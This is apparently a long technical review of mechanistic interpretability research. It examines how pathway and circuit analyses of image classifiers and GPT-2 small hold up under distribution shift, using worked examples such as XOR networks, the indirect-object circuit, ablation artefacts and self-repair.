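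Lyu, Pang and Wang (2024), in *Understanding the Role of Pathways in a Deep Neural Network*, traced pathways forwards from individual pixels through a version of VGG-16 trained on small photographs. For each of 5,696 feature maps (the outputs of the network's channels), they recorded the share of the image's pixels whose largest pathways led to it. They then calculated the distance between different images' lists of shares. They state in the abstract that the total number of pathways distinguishes original from deformed images, but in the experiments they report these distances instead.

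Lyu and colleagues found that the pathways for an image, a rotated copy that kept its predicted class and a rotated copy that changed class were all closer to one another than to the pathway for an image from the new class. This held across 297 groups of images, and cropping gave similar results in 189 groups. So even when rotation changed the network's answer, most of the pathways still resembled those of the original. In 400 groups of adversarial images, however, the pathways were further from those of the class the network assigned than the unaltered originals' pathways were. This fits poorly with the idea that an adversarial image follows the usual pathway of its new class, although Lyu and colleagues compared all the layers together and Wang and colleagues found the resemblance only in the later ones.

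The pathways differ slightly from the routes in the path formula because the method adds 1 to every weight so that pathways grow stronger from layer to layer. A pathway's size therefore doesn't measure the pixel's contribution to the original network's output. The distances for rotated images also lack a useful baseline. A rotated photograph should be closer to the original than an unrelated picture is, because it shares the original's colours and background. Comparing it with a second, unrotated photograph of the same class would show how much of the similarity goes beyond shared content.

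### Paths that the full network never used

*Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (2021) raises a more basic objection to Wang and colleagues' method. The paths the method selects for an image can include dead neurons, which output zero on that image in the original network. Such a path reproduces the network's answer by means the original network did not use.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose that an image makes unit A output 3 and unit B output 4, and that two later units feed the output:

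C = ReLU(A − B)

D = ReLU(B − 1)

output = C + D

In the full network, C is 0 and D is 3, so the output is 3 and the signal comes through B and D. If pruning removes B, C becomes 3 and D becomes 0. The output is still 3, but the signal now comes through A and C, even though C was inactive in the full network. The output is correct and the path is as short as the real one, so neither accuracy nor sparsity would reveal the mistake.

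If the search selects A and C for a familiar image and B and D for an unfamiliar one, an analyst would report that the network had changed routes, although the full network may have used B and D both times. Any circuit that researchers select only because it reproduces the output could have the same problem, especially if they replace the removed signals with zero.

*Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* instead proposes selecting neurons by their contribution to the response. In the example, removing C from the full network does not change the output, so C contributes zero and stays off the path. Removing D lowers the output from 3 to 0, so D is on the path.

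Paths selected this way in ReLU networks are also locally linear, meaning that the response along the path follows a single linear formula within some distance of the image. In the toy network from the beginning of this reference, for example, the output near (4, 3) is 2·x1 + 3·x2 − 3 because both gates stay open. Local linearity makes the path a more meaningful description of how the network responds to that image. But the distance may be tiny. At (1, 1.001), lowering x2 by just over 0.001 closes the second gate and changes the formula. Local linearity is therefore little help in predicting the effect of a large distortion.

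### How both accounts can be true

Studies that find weaker signals and studies that find changed paths can both be right, partly because they describe the network at different levels. If a ReLU unit's incoming sum is close to zero, almost any change to the image will switch its gate.

Suppose a layer has 1,000 units whose incoming sums follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that a slight blur adds an independent random change to each sum, with a standard deviation of 0.05. On average, about 16 gates will switch, half of them opening. The route has then changed by the strict definition, but the newly open units all had sums close to zero, and together they carry only about 0.06% of the layer's activity. A researcher counting gate switches would therefore find a change in nearly every image, even though the layer's overall signal would barely change.

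Fading can also cause gates to switch. In the following example, an unfamiliar image sends three units half their usual signal, and their biases stay the same.

| Unit | Usual signal | Bias | Usual sum | Sum with half the signal | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | −1 | 3 | 1 | stays open |
| Second | 2 | −1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | closes |
| Third | −1.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.25 | opens |

Only the strength of the incoming signals has changed, but one unit has left the route and another has joined it. If the signals fell to zero, only the third gate would be open, whatever the image showed. The mechanism that Kang and colleagues propose therefore seems to imply a change of route. As images become less familiar, more of them should produce the pattern of open gates set by the biases.

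Researchers could test whether an error comes from weaker signals by scaling the weighted signals at one layer back up to their usual strength and leaving the biases alone. In the example, doubling the halved signals restores all three gates to their usual states. If the same correction restored the right answer in a trained classifier, the error would have come from a change in strength, even if many gates had switched as a result. If the answer stayed wrong, the pattern of the signals must have changed too. The poorer fit between activity and weights suggests that the correction would only partly work.

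### The same unit on familiar and unfamiliar images

Measuring whole layers can hide a switch between units, and extracting paths can exaggerate one. A third approach follows individual units from familiar images to unfamiliar ones. Sarkar, Groth and colleagues (2023) built a tool for this called *Deephys*. For each unit, usually in the last layer before classification, it shows the images from each dataset that activate the unit most and compares how strongly the unit responds across datasets.

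One measure is the activation ratio, a unit's highest responses to unfamiliar images divided by its highest responses to familiar ones. In an 18-layer network trained on photographs, one unit responded most to old buildings. Sketches of similar buildings also activated it, with a ratio of 86.6%. A unit that responded to animals in water had a ratio of 61.4%. Both units seem to have kept responding to the same subjects, but their responses weakened by different amounts, which is consistent with a quantitative change.

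Sarkar and colleagues also trained a small network on handwritten digits in which each digit had its own colour, then tested it with the colours swapped between digits. Many units responded more to colour than to shape. Two such units kept 91% and 83.5% of their usual response, but now for different digits. The network classified one "0" as a "2" because the digit was orange.

The units kept the same role, detecting the same colours as before, but the relationship between colours and digits in the images had changed. A network can therefore fail under distribution shift because its processing has stayed the same. The orange "0" took a route that was unusual for a zero but usual for an orange digit, so whether a route counts as changed depends on which familiar images serve as the comparison.

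To summarise many units at once, Sarkar and colleagues used two scores. The novelty score takes each unit's average response to its most activating class and subtracts the unfamiliar value from the familiar one, ignoring units whose response grew. The spurious score measures whether a unit still prefers the same classes:

spurious score = 1 − |rank correlation between the unit's average responses to each class in the two datasets|

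Swapping the colours gave low novelty and high spurious scores, and introducing completely new colours gave high novelty and medium spurious scores. In the network trained on photographs, sketches produced medium novelty and high spurious scores. Pictures with added painting styles produced higher novelty scores but somewhat lower spurious scores.

Because the formula takes an absolute value, a unit whose class preferences reverse completely gets the same spurious score as one whose preferences do not change. For example, if a unit's average responses to three classes change from 3, 2 and 1 to 1, 2 and 3, the rank correlation is −1 and the spurious score is 0. Like the activity measures in the face studies, neither score shows whether a unit affects the answer.

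### Combining weights with activity

These methods date from 2018 to 2024, and most of the classifiers they examined are now old. In *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Khaitan and Banerjee (2026) return to the idea of a path but analyse whole classes of images instead of single images. For every connection in a fully connected layer, they multiply the weight by the incoming activity and apply a threshold to the product to decide whether the connection is significant. They then calculate how often each connection is significant for each class, and how much these frequencies differ between classes.

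The measure of difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of frequencies are identical. If a connection is significant in 90% of one class's images and 10% of another's, it adds about 1.76 to the divergence. If the frequencies move to 60% and 40%, it adds only 0.08. The two classes are then much harder to tell apart, even though the network still uses the connection for both.

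The test used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and ImageNet-R, which contains artistic versions of the same kinds of objects. The networks were two convolutional classifiers, InceptionV3 and ResNet50, and a vision transformer, ViT-B/32.

| Network | Divergence between classes, photographs | Divergence between classes, artistic versions |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.365 | 0.064 |
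| ResNet50 | 0.227 | 0.078 |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.121 | 0.034 |

The divergence fell by between 66% and 83%. This is consistent with the drift towards a constant, because predictions can only become more alike if the differences between classes shrink somewhere in the network. In InceptionV3, the artistic images also made more connections significant. Khaitan and Banerjee also report that the frequencies became less predictable within each class, but in their figures this is true only for ResNet50 and ViT-B/32. For InceptionV3, entropy, their measure of unpredictability, fell from 0.299 to 0.265.

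Their comparison with simpler measures supports combining weights with activity. They trained one copy of InceptionV3 on randomly shuffled labels, so that it could only memorise its training images. The divergence between classes was 0.012 in this copy, compared with 0.365 in the normal network. A measure based on activity alone instead put the classes further apart in the copy than in the normal network.

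The rule for significance makes the increase in active connections hard to interpret. As published, it counts a connection as significant if the size of its contribution exceeds a multiple of the sum of all contributions to the same unit. When that sum is negative, the threshold is negative too, so every connection passes, however small its contribution. For example, contributions of 3, −1 and −4 sum to −2, so all three connections are significant. A rise in the number of significant connections could therefore mean that more units receive negative sums, not that more connections carry useful information.

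The analysis covers only fully connected layers, which in ResNet50 means the final one, so it cannot show where in the network the classes begin to converge. Khaitan and Banerjee present the measure as a diagnostic of robustness, and other researchers use circuits in vision transformers for the same purpose. But the measure also responds to very mild shifts. In a smaller network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the divergence in the last layer fell by almost a third, from 0.282 on the original test images to 0.193 on CIFAR-10.1, a replacement test set meant to be equivalent. It fell by 59% on images from a different source.

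## Small networks in which every candidate circuit can be listed

To show that a network switched circuits, researchers have to know which circuit it used before the switch. Other circuits might pass the same test as the one they identified. A computer can check every possible circuit in a network with only a few units, but a large classifier or language model has too many.

### Eighty-five circuits for one logic gate

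In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained small networks to compute logic gates, which take inputs of 0 or 1 and return 0 or 1. Their main example is XOR ("exclusive or"), which returns 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The XOR network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed it perfectly.

Every possible circuit was run as a separate network, with all the units and connections outside it deleted. Eighty-five circuits had zero error, meaning their answers matched the full network's on all the validation inputs.

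They then looked for interpretations of each circuit. An interpretation assigns a logic gate to every unit, and it is valid if the unit's signals are consistent with that gate. A single unit often fits more than one gate. Suppose that a unit outputs the average of two inputs, a and b:

| Inputs (a, b) | Unit's output | Read as 1 if above 0.25 | Read as 1 if above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
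| (0, 1) or (1, 0) | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The unit computes OR with the lower cut-off and AND with the higher one. The number of possible combinations of such choices multiplies with each unit, and the 85 circuits averaged 535.8 valid interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and searching for units that might carry it out. They tested candidates with interchange interventions, patching activations in the network, making the matching change in the algorithm, and checking whether the two still gave the same output. They tried only two algorithms for XOR on this network, and both passed perfectly, with 159 ways of matching their steps to units.

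When the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that started with algorithms. The count from the circuit search is a lower bound, because that search skipped circuits that kept 70% or more of the network. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit.

Training conditions affected the number of explanations but did not remove the problem. Networks that learned several gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates. Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of circuits from 52.3 to 28.6 but raised the total number of interpretations from 107,000 to 285,000. Networks that saw some inputs more often than others tended to have more circuits. The size of that effect is doubtful, since the fitted line predicts −96 circuits for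 perfectly balanced training data.

In a larger network that classified handwritten digits as zeros or ones, Méloux and colleagues could search only the last few layers, where they found 3,209 valid circuits. Each can be combined with any valid circuit in the earlier layers, so the whole network has at least 3,209 valid circuits.

These counts probably overstate the number of serious competing explanations. Some circuits may be copies of others with an idle connection added. Others may rely on paths that the full network never used, as can happen when researchers search an image classifier for a path that preserves its answer. Choosing the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation in these experiments. Méloux and colleagues also question why one extra unit should rule out an entirely different explanation.

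Under distribution shift, a claim about a route change depends on which components are in the circuit, so having 85 candidate circuits makes it hard to establish. A claim about a role change also depends on what each component computes, so the difficulty extends to all 45,543 interpretations.

### How two correct circuits lead to opposite conclusions

A network with four ReLU units is small enough to work through by hand:

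P = ReLU(a − b)

Q = ReLU(b − a)

R = ReLU(a + b)

S = ReLU(a + b − 1)

score = P + Q + R − 2S

The network outputs 1 if the score is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise. It computes XOR, with a score of 2 for (0, 1) and (1, 0) and a score of 0 for (0, 0) and (1, 1). But units P and Q also compute XOR on their own, and so do R and S. Of the 16 possible selections of units, 6 have zero error, including the full network.

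The table compares the full network with the two smallest circuits, giving each answer with its score in brackets.

| Test | Full network | P and Q only | R and S only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input (0, 1) | 1 (2) | 1 (1) | 1 (1) |
| Input (0, 10) | 1 (2) | 1 (10) | 0 (−8) |
| Input (2, 3) | 0 (−2) | 1 (1) | 0 (−3) |
| Input (0, 1), Q removed | 1 (1) | 0 (0) | 1 (1) |
| Input (0, 1), R removed | 1 (1) | 1 (1) | 0 (0) |
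| Input (1, 1), S removed | 1 (2) | 0 (0) | 1 (2) |

Suppose one analyst has found the circuit with P and Q, and another has found the one with R and S. Both circuits are perfect on the ordinary inputs. Both analysts then run a transfer test on (2, 3). The P and Q circuit fails, so the first analyst reports a route change. The R and S circuit passes, so the second reports that the route stayed the same. If they test on (0, 10) instead, they swap conclusions.

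Testing on more unfamiliar inputs rules out five of the six circuits with zero error. Only the full network gives the right answers on (0, 10), (10, 0) and (2, 3), which leaves the analysts without the sparse circuit they were looking for.

Interventions show that the two routes back each other up, which the ordinary outputs cannot show. Removing Q changes the P and Q circuit's answer on (0, 1), but the full network still answers 1 because R supplies enough signal. Likewise, removing R changes the R and S circuit's answer but not the full network's, because Q supplies enough signal. Removing both Q and R lowers the full network's score to 0 and changes its answer. The last row favours the R and S circuit, because the P and Q circuit wrongly implies that S makes no difference. The R and S circuit therefore predicts two of the three interventions correctly and the P and Q circuit predicts one,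 but neither describes the whole mechanism.

### Trying the same tests on trained networks

Experiments with trained XOR networks, using tanh units instead of ReLU, gave less decisive results. Two leading circuits matched the full network on all four ordinary inputs. Small random changes to the inputs occasionally made each circuit's output differ from the network's, but did not clearly distinguish the two circuits. Larger changes, such as replacing (0, 1) with (0, 10), did not distinguish them either.

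The result depended on how the full network had learned XOR. The first network was trained on noisy inputs, which taught it roughly where the boundary between the two answers should lie. A second network was trained with almost no noise, so training did little to determine its behaviour away from the four ordinary inputs. Its circuits differed more, but their ranking depended on the test: one did better with noise and another with distant inputs. Under noise, some circuits computed XOR more accurately than the full network. This counts against them as explanations, because a circuit should also reproduce the network's mistakes.

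The experiments on the first network then changed internal values in four ways:

- **Units inside the circuit, normal values.** The same change to the circuit and the full network should have the same effect on both. One of the two leading circuits followed the full network slightly more closely.
- **Units inside the circuit, extreme values.** Most circuits passed, probably because tanh is almost flat at extreme values and hides any differences.
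- **Units outside the circuit, normal values.** The full network's answer should not change if these units are irrelevant, and it barely did.
- **Units outside the circuit, extreme values.** The full network's answers changed, and every circuit failed.

One circuit did slightly better on average. Interventions revealed a difference between circuits that inputs and outputs alone had not, but they also showed that the excluded units were irrelevant only when their activations stayed within their usual range.

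The last test alone doesn't show that the circuits are bad explanations, because there may be no input that produces the extreme values set by hand. But an unfamiliar input might well push an excluded unit outside its usual range. To apply a circuit under distribution shift, an analyst should therefore record the excluded units' values on the unfamiliar inputs and use those values in the intervention.

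### Testing one circuit without listing its rivals

Published circuits in language models come from networks too large for every candidate circuit to be listed. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) presents statistical tests for comparing a single circuit with three ideal properties.

The test for preserved behaviour compares the scores of the circuit and the full model on each example. If the two are equivalent, each should outscore the other about half the time, and Shi and colleagues allowed a deviation of up to 10 percentage points. The test measures how often one outscores the other but not by how much, so a circuit that scored 0.001 below the model on every example would fail, while one that scored far higher on half the examples and far lower on the rest would pass.

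The test for localization is to remove the circuit and check whether the scores from the rest of the model still vary with the full model's scores. If they do, some of the information needed for the task lies outside the circuit.

The minimality test removes one edge at a time and measures how much the circuit's score changes. For comparison, the researchers add a random path to the circuit and remove an edge from that path, which presumably does nothing useful. An edge counts as unnecessary if there is significant evidence that its effect does not exceed those of at least 90% of these random edges.

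Shi and colleagues applied the tests to six circuits. Two came from transformers that the program Tracr built from written instructions, so the correct circuit was known in advance. Other researchers had found the remaining four in trained models. The percentages are how often the circuit outscored the full model.

| Task | Model | Preserved behaviour | Localization | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
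| Reversing a sequence | Built by Tracr | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Calculating how common a token is | Built by Tracr | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Continuing repeated text | Two-layer transformer | Fail (3%) | Pass | Pass |
| Choosing the right name in a sentence | GPT-2 small | Fail (24%) | Fail | Fail |
| Completing a date with a later year | GPT-2 small | Fail (7%) | Fail | Fail |
| Naming the next variable in a code comment | Four-layer transformer | Fail (10%) | Fail | Unclear |

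The last result is unclear because Shi and colleagues call the code-comment circuit minimal in the main text but report in the appendix that fewer than half of its edges stood out from the random ones. The repeated-text circuit's pass on localization is also weaker than it looks. The test found no significant dependence, but the data set had only 40 sequences, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the test misses a real dependence.

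The failures do not mean that the circuits are arbitrary. A more lenient test compared each circuit with 100 random ones. To pass at the usual 5% significance level, a circuit had to be more faithful than at least 96 of them, which is evidence that it is more faithful than at least 90% of all such random circuits. The two GPT-2 circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. However, removing about half of the date circuit's edges, or a fifth of the name circuit's, had little effect on faithfulness, so both could be made smaller.

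In GPT-2 small, removing either circuit did more damage than removing every edge in the model when the removed signals were replaced with signals from a prompt with key words changed. This did not happen when they were replaced with zeros. The choice of replacement can therefore determine whether a circuit appears necessary.

None of the three main tests directly checks whether a circuit is unique, but the localization test can reveal another circuit that computes the same function. In the four-unit network, the circuit made up of P and Q gives the right answer on every ordinary input, and neither unit can be dropped from it. But removing both leaves R and S, which still compute XOR, so the P and Q circuit fails the localization test.

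### What replaces noise, priors and the complexity penalty

Like dynamic causal modelling, this research compares competing accounts of how a system is connected. But much of the usefulness of Bayesian comparison in dynamic causal modelling depends on uncertainty that is absent in a trained network.

In a brain scan, noise determines how much a mismatch between prediction and recording counts against a model. An artificial network normally has no such noise, so a single mismatch shows that a circuit is not an exact copy. Researchers who want to accept approximate circuits have to choose how much mismatch to tolerate. Shi and colleagues use comparisons with random circuits or edges in place of noise. Their percentages describe variation between examples and between random circuits, not uncertainty about what the network did.

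A circuit also has no unknown connection strengths to average over, because its weights come from the trained network. If a circuit has to match every answer exactly, it assigns the observed answers a probability of 1 if it has zero error and 0 otherwise. The 85 XOR circuits all have zero error, so the Bayes factor between any two of them is 1. If all 85 start with equal probability, each ends with about 1.2%, however many times the same inputs are repeated. Only an input or an intervention on which the circuits disagree can change their relative probabilities.

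The conclusion then depends more on the researcher's prior assumptions, especially about how a network may store information. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can match any algorithm if the map that translates the network's activity into the algorithm's steps can be arbitrarily complex. In one experiment, language models with random weights passed 100% of interchange interventions for an algorithm that picks the right name in a sentence. The models could not do this task themselves, so the match evidently came from the map.

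Restricting the maps to linear ones avoids this result, but it assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is evidence that some is stored nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to trade a map's accuracy against its complexity. They also found that as training progressed, simpler maps became enough for a perfect match, so the complexity required may indicate how much of the algorithm the network has learned.

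Circuit size has the same problem. In dynamic causal modelling, the penalty for complexity follows from averaging over a model's parameters, but for a circuit, researchers usually have to choose the penalty per edge themselves. Suppose one circuit has 10 edges and a 2% error rate, and another has 6 edges and a 5% error rate, and the circuit with the lower total of error and penalty is preferred. With a penalty of half a percentage point per edge, the larger circuit is preferred, with a total of 7 against 8. With a penalty of one point, the smaller one is preferred, with 11 against 12. An analysis that uses one penalty for familiar inputs and another for unfamiliar ones could report a change of route that comes entirely from the difference in penalties.

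Full access to the network partly makes up for these difficulties, because researchers can find an input or intervention for which two circuits give different outputs and run it immediately.

### Whether it matters that several explanations fit

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that having several valid explanations may be harmless if each one predicts the network's behaviour and helps people control it. They cite a dispute over interventions that can activate dormant pathways and so may misrepresent how a network normally works. Defenders of the method replied, in part, that its explanations were still useful for prediction and control. Physics has a precedent in the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe different underlying quantities but predict the same experimental results.

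This is a good reply when the explanations agree under every relevant intervention. Someone who only wants to know which units to remove to stop a behaviour can use any circuit that predicts the effect correctly. Two sets of gate labels for the same circuit may also be interchangeable for questions about routes, because both sets involve the same components.

The reply is much weaker for circuits with different components. Treating a circuit as a complete explanation implies that removing anything outside it will not matter. Two circuits therefore give different predictions about removing any component that only one of them contains, unless that component has no effect in either case. The P and Q circuit and the R and S circuit give the same outputs on all four ordinary inputs, but their predictions differ when Q is removed. Agreement between rival circuits on familiar inputs does not establish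 that they will agree after a distribution shift.

When researchers can list every circuit, they can test all the sparse circuits that work on familiar inputs on the unfamiliar ones, rather than choosing one arbitrarily. If at least one still works, the results can be explained without a route change. If none does, the case for a route change is considerably stronger than if only a single circuit had been tested and failed, although a redundant route that was active all along could produce the same result. Ablating the suspected new components on familiar inputs, separately and together with the old ones, would help rule that out.

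## One sentence task in GPT-2 small with its wording changed

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so nobody can list all its circuits as Méloux and colleagues did for their XOR network. But researchers have studied in unusual detail the circuit that chooses the right name to complete a sentence, which is the one that failed all three of Shi and colleagues' main tests. Because so much is known about this circuit, changing the wording of the sentence is a good way to look for changes in strength, route or role.

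### The task and the published circuit

In the indirect-object task, the model continues a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. "John" is the subject, and researchers call its first mention S1 and its second S2.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, built sentences like this from 15 templates and 100 first names. GPT-2 small preferred the right name to the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The average logit difference was 3.56, which corresponds to the right name being about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. They describe an algorithm with three steps:

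1. Identify all the names so far (John, Mary, John).
2. Remove any name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

They found a circuit of 26 heads in seven groups that appears to carry out these steps:

| Type of head | Number | Job in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Copy information about "John" to the word after its first mention |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition |
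| Induction heads | 4 | Detect the same repetition from the word after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Carry this signal to the end of the sentence, where it steers the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | 3 | Attend to the remaining name and raise its probability |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the probability of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Take over if the name movers stop working |

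The S-inhibition heads send information about both the repeated name and the position of its first mention. Wang and colleagues separated the two by patching in these heads' outputs from altered sentences. Reversing only the name information lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to 1.77, but reversing only the position information lowered it to −0.99, so the model preferred "John". The circuit therefore depends more on the position of the first mention than on the name itself.

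To run the circuit alone, Wang and colleagues kept each head's output only at the positions where it seemed to matter. They replaced all other head outputs with averages over sentences that had the same template but three unrelated names. These averages preserve where names appear, but not which names they are or whether any name is repeated. The circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference.

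### What happens when both names repeat

The algorithm works only if exactly one of the two names repeats. In "John and Mary went to the store. Mary was in a good mood. John gave a drink to", both names repeat, so the second step removes both and the third has nothing to output. If the model did only this, its logit difference should fall to about zero. A rule that favoured the less frequent name would not help either, because each name appears twice, and adding a third "Mary" would make the rule favour "John", the wrong answer.

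When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that repeated the right name, the average logit difference fell to 1.23 and the model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time. When the extra sentence repeated the subject instead, the logit difference was 3.64 and the error rate was only 0.4%. The damage therefore came from repeating the right name, not from the extra sentence itself. The algorithm doesn't explain why the model still preferred the right name in more than three-quarters of cases.

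Nainani and colleagues ran both the published circuit and the full model on sentences that mentioned the right name two or three times. Their templates differed from those of Wang and colleagues, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable.

| Mentions of the right name before the answer | Logit difference, full model | Logit difference, circuit alone | Circuit divided by model |
|---|---|---|---|
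| One | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.90 |
| Two | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.29 |
| Three | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.59 |

Each repetition lowers the full model's confidence in the right name, although it still gives "Mary" about three times the probability of "John" when "Mary" occurs three times. The circuit, however, scores slightly higher on these tripled sentences than on the ordinary ones, even though its algorithm should fail most clearly on the tripled ones.

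### S2 Hacking

Nainani and colleagues traced the circuit's high scores to the ablation and named the effect "S2 Hacking" after the second mention of the subject. Wang and colleagues' definition of the circuit helps explain how the effect works.

In the full model, the heads that detect repeated names are not limited to the subject. They can also respond to the second "Mary", which repeats an earlier name. Wang and colleagues observed that the S-inhibition heads then attend to the second mention of both names. The name movers therefore receive competing signals, one against John and one against Mary.

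The circuit alone lacks the signal against Mary. The ordinary sentences had no second "Mary", so the circuit includes no heads at that position, and running it alone ablates everything there. Only the signal against John remains, so the name movers copy "Mary" much as they would if the name had occurred only once. This explains why the circuit scores about the same on the tripled sentences (3.174) as on the ordinary ones (3.119).

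As an invented example, suppose the S-inhibition heads can lower the names' scores by 4 points in total, divided in proportion to their attention. On an ordinary sentence, John loses all 4, so Mary leads by 4. If 65% of the attention goes to the second "John" and 35% to the second "Mary", John loses 2.6 points and Mary loses 1.4, so her lead shrinks to 1.2. Ablating the signal against Mary increases her lead to 2.6, or to 4 if all the attention returns to the second "John".

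The circuit's logit difference was 0.37 below the model's on ordinary sentences but 1.95 above it on the tripled ones, an error more than five times as large. Rai and colleagues count only shortfalls as failures, so the circuit would still pass by their standard. A test of whether the model still works in the same way should penalise errors in both directions.

### How much of the circuit the model reuses

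The old circuit's success is therefore weak evidence of how the model handles the new sentences. Nainani and colleagues got better evidence by searching for new circuits on the sentences with repeated names. Both new circuits contained every component of the original. They shared 92% of its edges when the correct name occurred twice and 85% when it occurred three times. The differences were additional inputs to components already in use.

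The model seems mostly to reuse the original circuit, with a small change of route and a weaker overall preference for the right name. The change is not purely one of strength, because the added edges carry information from the repeated name that the original circuit did not have. Some heads also perform the same function at a new position, which counts as a change of route only if each token position has its own edges.

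The complete overlap in components is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Li and Subramani's ablations suggest that even different tasks rely on mostly the same heads. Comparing edges is a stricter test, because a head can stay in use while its inputs change.

Even the edge figures would be easier to interpret with a baseline. Researchers could randomly split the ordinary sentences into two halves, find a circuit using each half and measure the overlap. If those two circuits also shared about 92% of their edges, there would be no evidence that doubling the name changed the circuit. If they shared 99%, the extra edges would probably be a real response to the repetition.

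### The circuit's worst cases

The circuit can also fail on ordinary sentences, though an average score hides this. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso looked for the sentences on which the circuit's next-word probabilities differed most from the full model's, as measured by KL divergence. If the model were certain of one word, a divergence of 5 would mean that the circuit gave that word a probability of e⁻⁵, or about 0.7%.

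They ablated everything outside the circuit by replacing its signals with those from a second sentence, which contained three different names. In one version of the test, the second sentence could be any from a sample of 1,000. In the other, it had the same place and object as the first sentence, as in the data originally used with this method. Each version covered a million pairs of sentences.

| Source of the replacement signals | Mean divergence | 99th percentile | Highest |
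|---|---|---|---|
| Any sentence from the sample | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| A sentence with the same place and object | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |

(The list of the ten worst pairs for the second version starts at 7.07, not 8.83, and the paper does not explain the difference.)

The first version is very demanding. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend it by arguing that the published algorithm does not use the place or the object, so changing them should not matter. But the divergence covers every possible next word, not just the two names. In the worst pair, the model's top answer was "Tiffany" and the circuit's was "them". The replacement signals came from a sentence in which Daniel gives a drink after Samuel and Adam have gone to the garden, where "them" would be a sensible next word. The circuit may therefore have failed partly because the replacement signals favoured a different kind of answer.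 Even so, the failure shows that parts outside the circuit can strongly influence the output.

The second version avoids much of this problem, so its failures are harder to dismiss. In all ten of the worst pairs, the full model chose the right name while the circuit chose the subject. In one, Jacob and Stephen have fun at a house, then Jacob gives a necklace, and the circuit's top answer for the recipient was "Jacob". Chance may have contributed to some of these errors, because in four of the ten pairs the replacement sentence included one of the original sentence's names, and the replacement signals may have carried information about that name.

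The object in the sentence also seems to matter. "Kiss" and "necklace" were two of the eight possible objects, but they appear in seven of those ten pairs. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit are inactive in most contexts but become active when the object is romantic. If so, changing one word in an otherwise ordinary sentence would cause a route change. They did not trace the components responsible, so this remains a hypothesis. A direct test would be to ablate the suspected components in sentences about kisses and in sentences about snacks, and check whether performance drops only on the sentences about kisses.

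Not every published circuit fails this way. The circuit for completing a date with a later year, also in GPT-2 small, had a mean divergence of 0.08 and a maximum of 0.60 with matched replacements.

A circuit that fails on a few strange sentences may fail just as often on ordinary ones, so researchers studying unfamiliar inputs should compare the whole range of errors on both kinds of sentence. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculated that if researchers draw 1,736 independent sentences and take the 99.5th percentile of their divergences, there is a 99% chance that this figure is at least as high as the true 99th percentile. No sample can give a similar guarantee for the worst sentence unless it includes every sentence.

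### When an ablation changes the route

The eight backup name movers pose a different problem because the experiment itself activates them. Wang and colleagues discovered them when they ablated all three name movers together to check for other heads that did the same thing. The logit difference fell by only 5%. Heads that had contributed little before the ablation now contributed the most, and one negative name mover had switched from lowering the right name's probability to raising it.

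Researchers call this self-repair, or the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that regrew its lost heads. Wang and colleagues say the mechanism is unclear, but hypothesize that self-repair results from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network and so favors networks that can work without them.

Self-repair can make an important head seem almost irrelevant. For example, a head might contribute 3 points to the right answer while a backup head contributes 0.2. If ablating the first head raises the backup's contribution to 2.8, the total falls only from 3.2 to 2.8. Judged by the ablation, the first head would seem to be worth 0.4 points, although it contributed 3 of the 3.2 points in the intact model.

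Compensation by a backup can also distort a comparison between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Suppose that the head contributes 3 points on both, but its backup makes up 2.6 of them on familiar inputs and only 1 on unfamiliar ones. Ablating the head then lowers the score by 0.4 points on familiar inputs and 2 on unfamiliar ones. An analyst might conclude that the model relies on this head far more on unfamiliar inputs, when only the backup's compensation differs.

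Wang and colleagues' main method, path patching, avoids this by preventing other heads from responding. To measure a head's direct effect on the output, they did the following:

1. Run the model on an ordinary sentence and on a version with random names, and store the signals from both runs.
2. Run the ordinary sentence again, but give the chosen head its signal from the random-name version.
3. Hold every other attention head at its value from the first ordinary run, so that no backup can take over.
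4. Measure how far the logit difference falls.

A large fall here combined with a small fall under ordinary ablation suggests self-repair. Researchers who study distribution shift could report both figures for each kind of input. The first measures what a head contributes in the intact network, and the second measures how well the network does without it.

Even with eight backup heads included, the circuit fails to predict how the full model responds when some sets of heads are removed. Wang and colleagues searched for sets whose removal would affect the circuit and the model very differently. Removing the worst set they found left the circuit's and the model's logit differences 3.09 apart, a gap almost as large as the model's entire score on the task.

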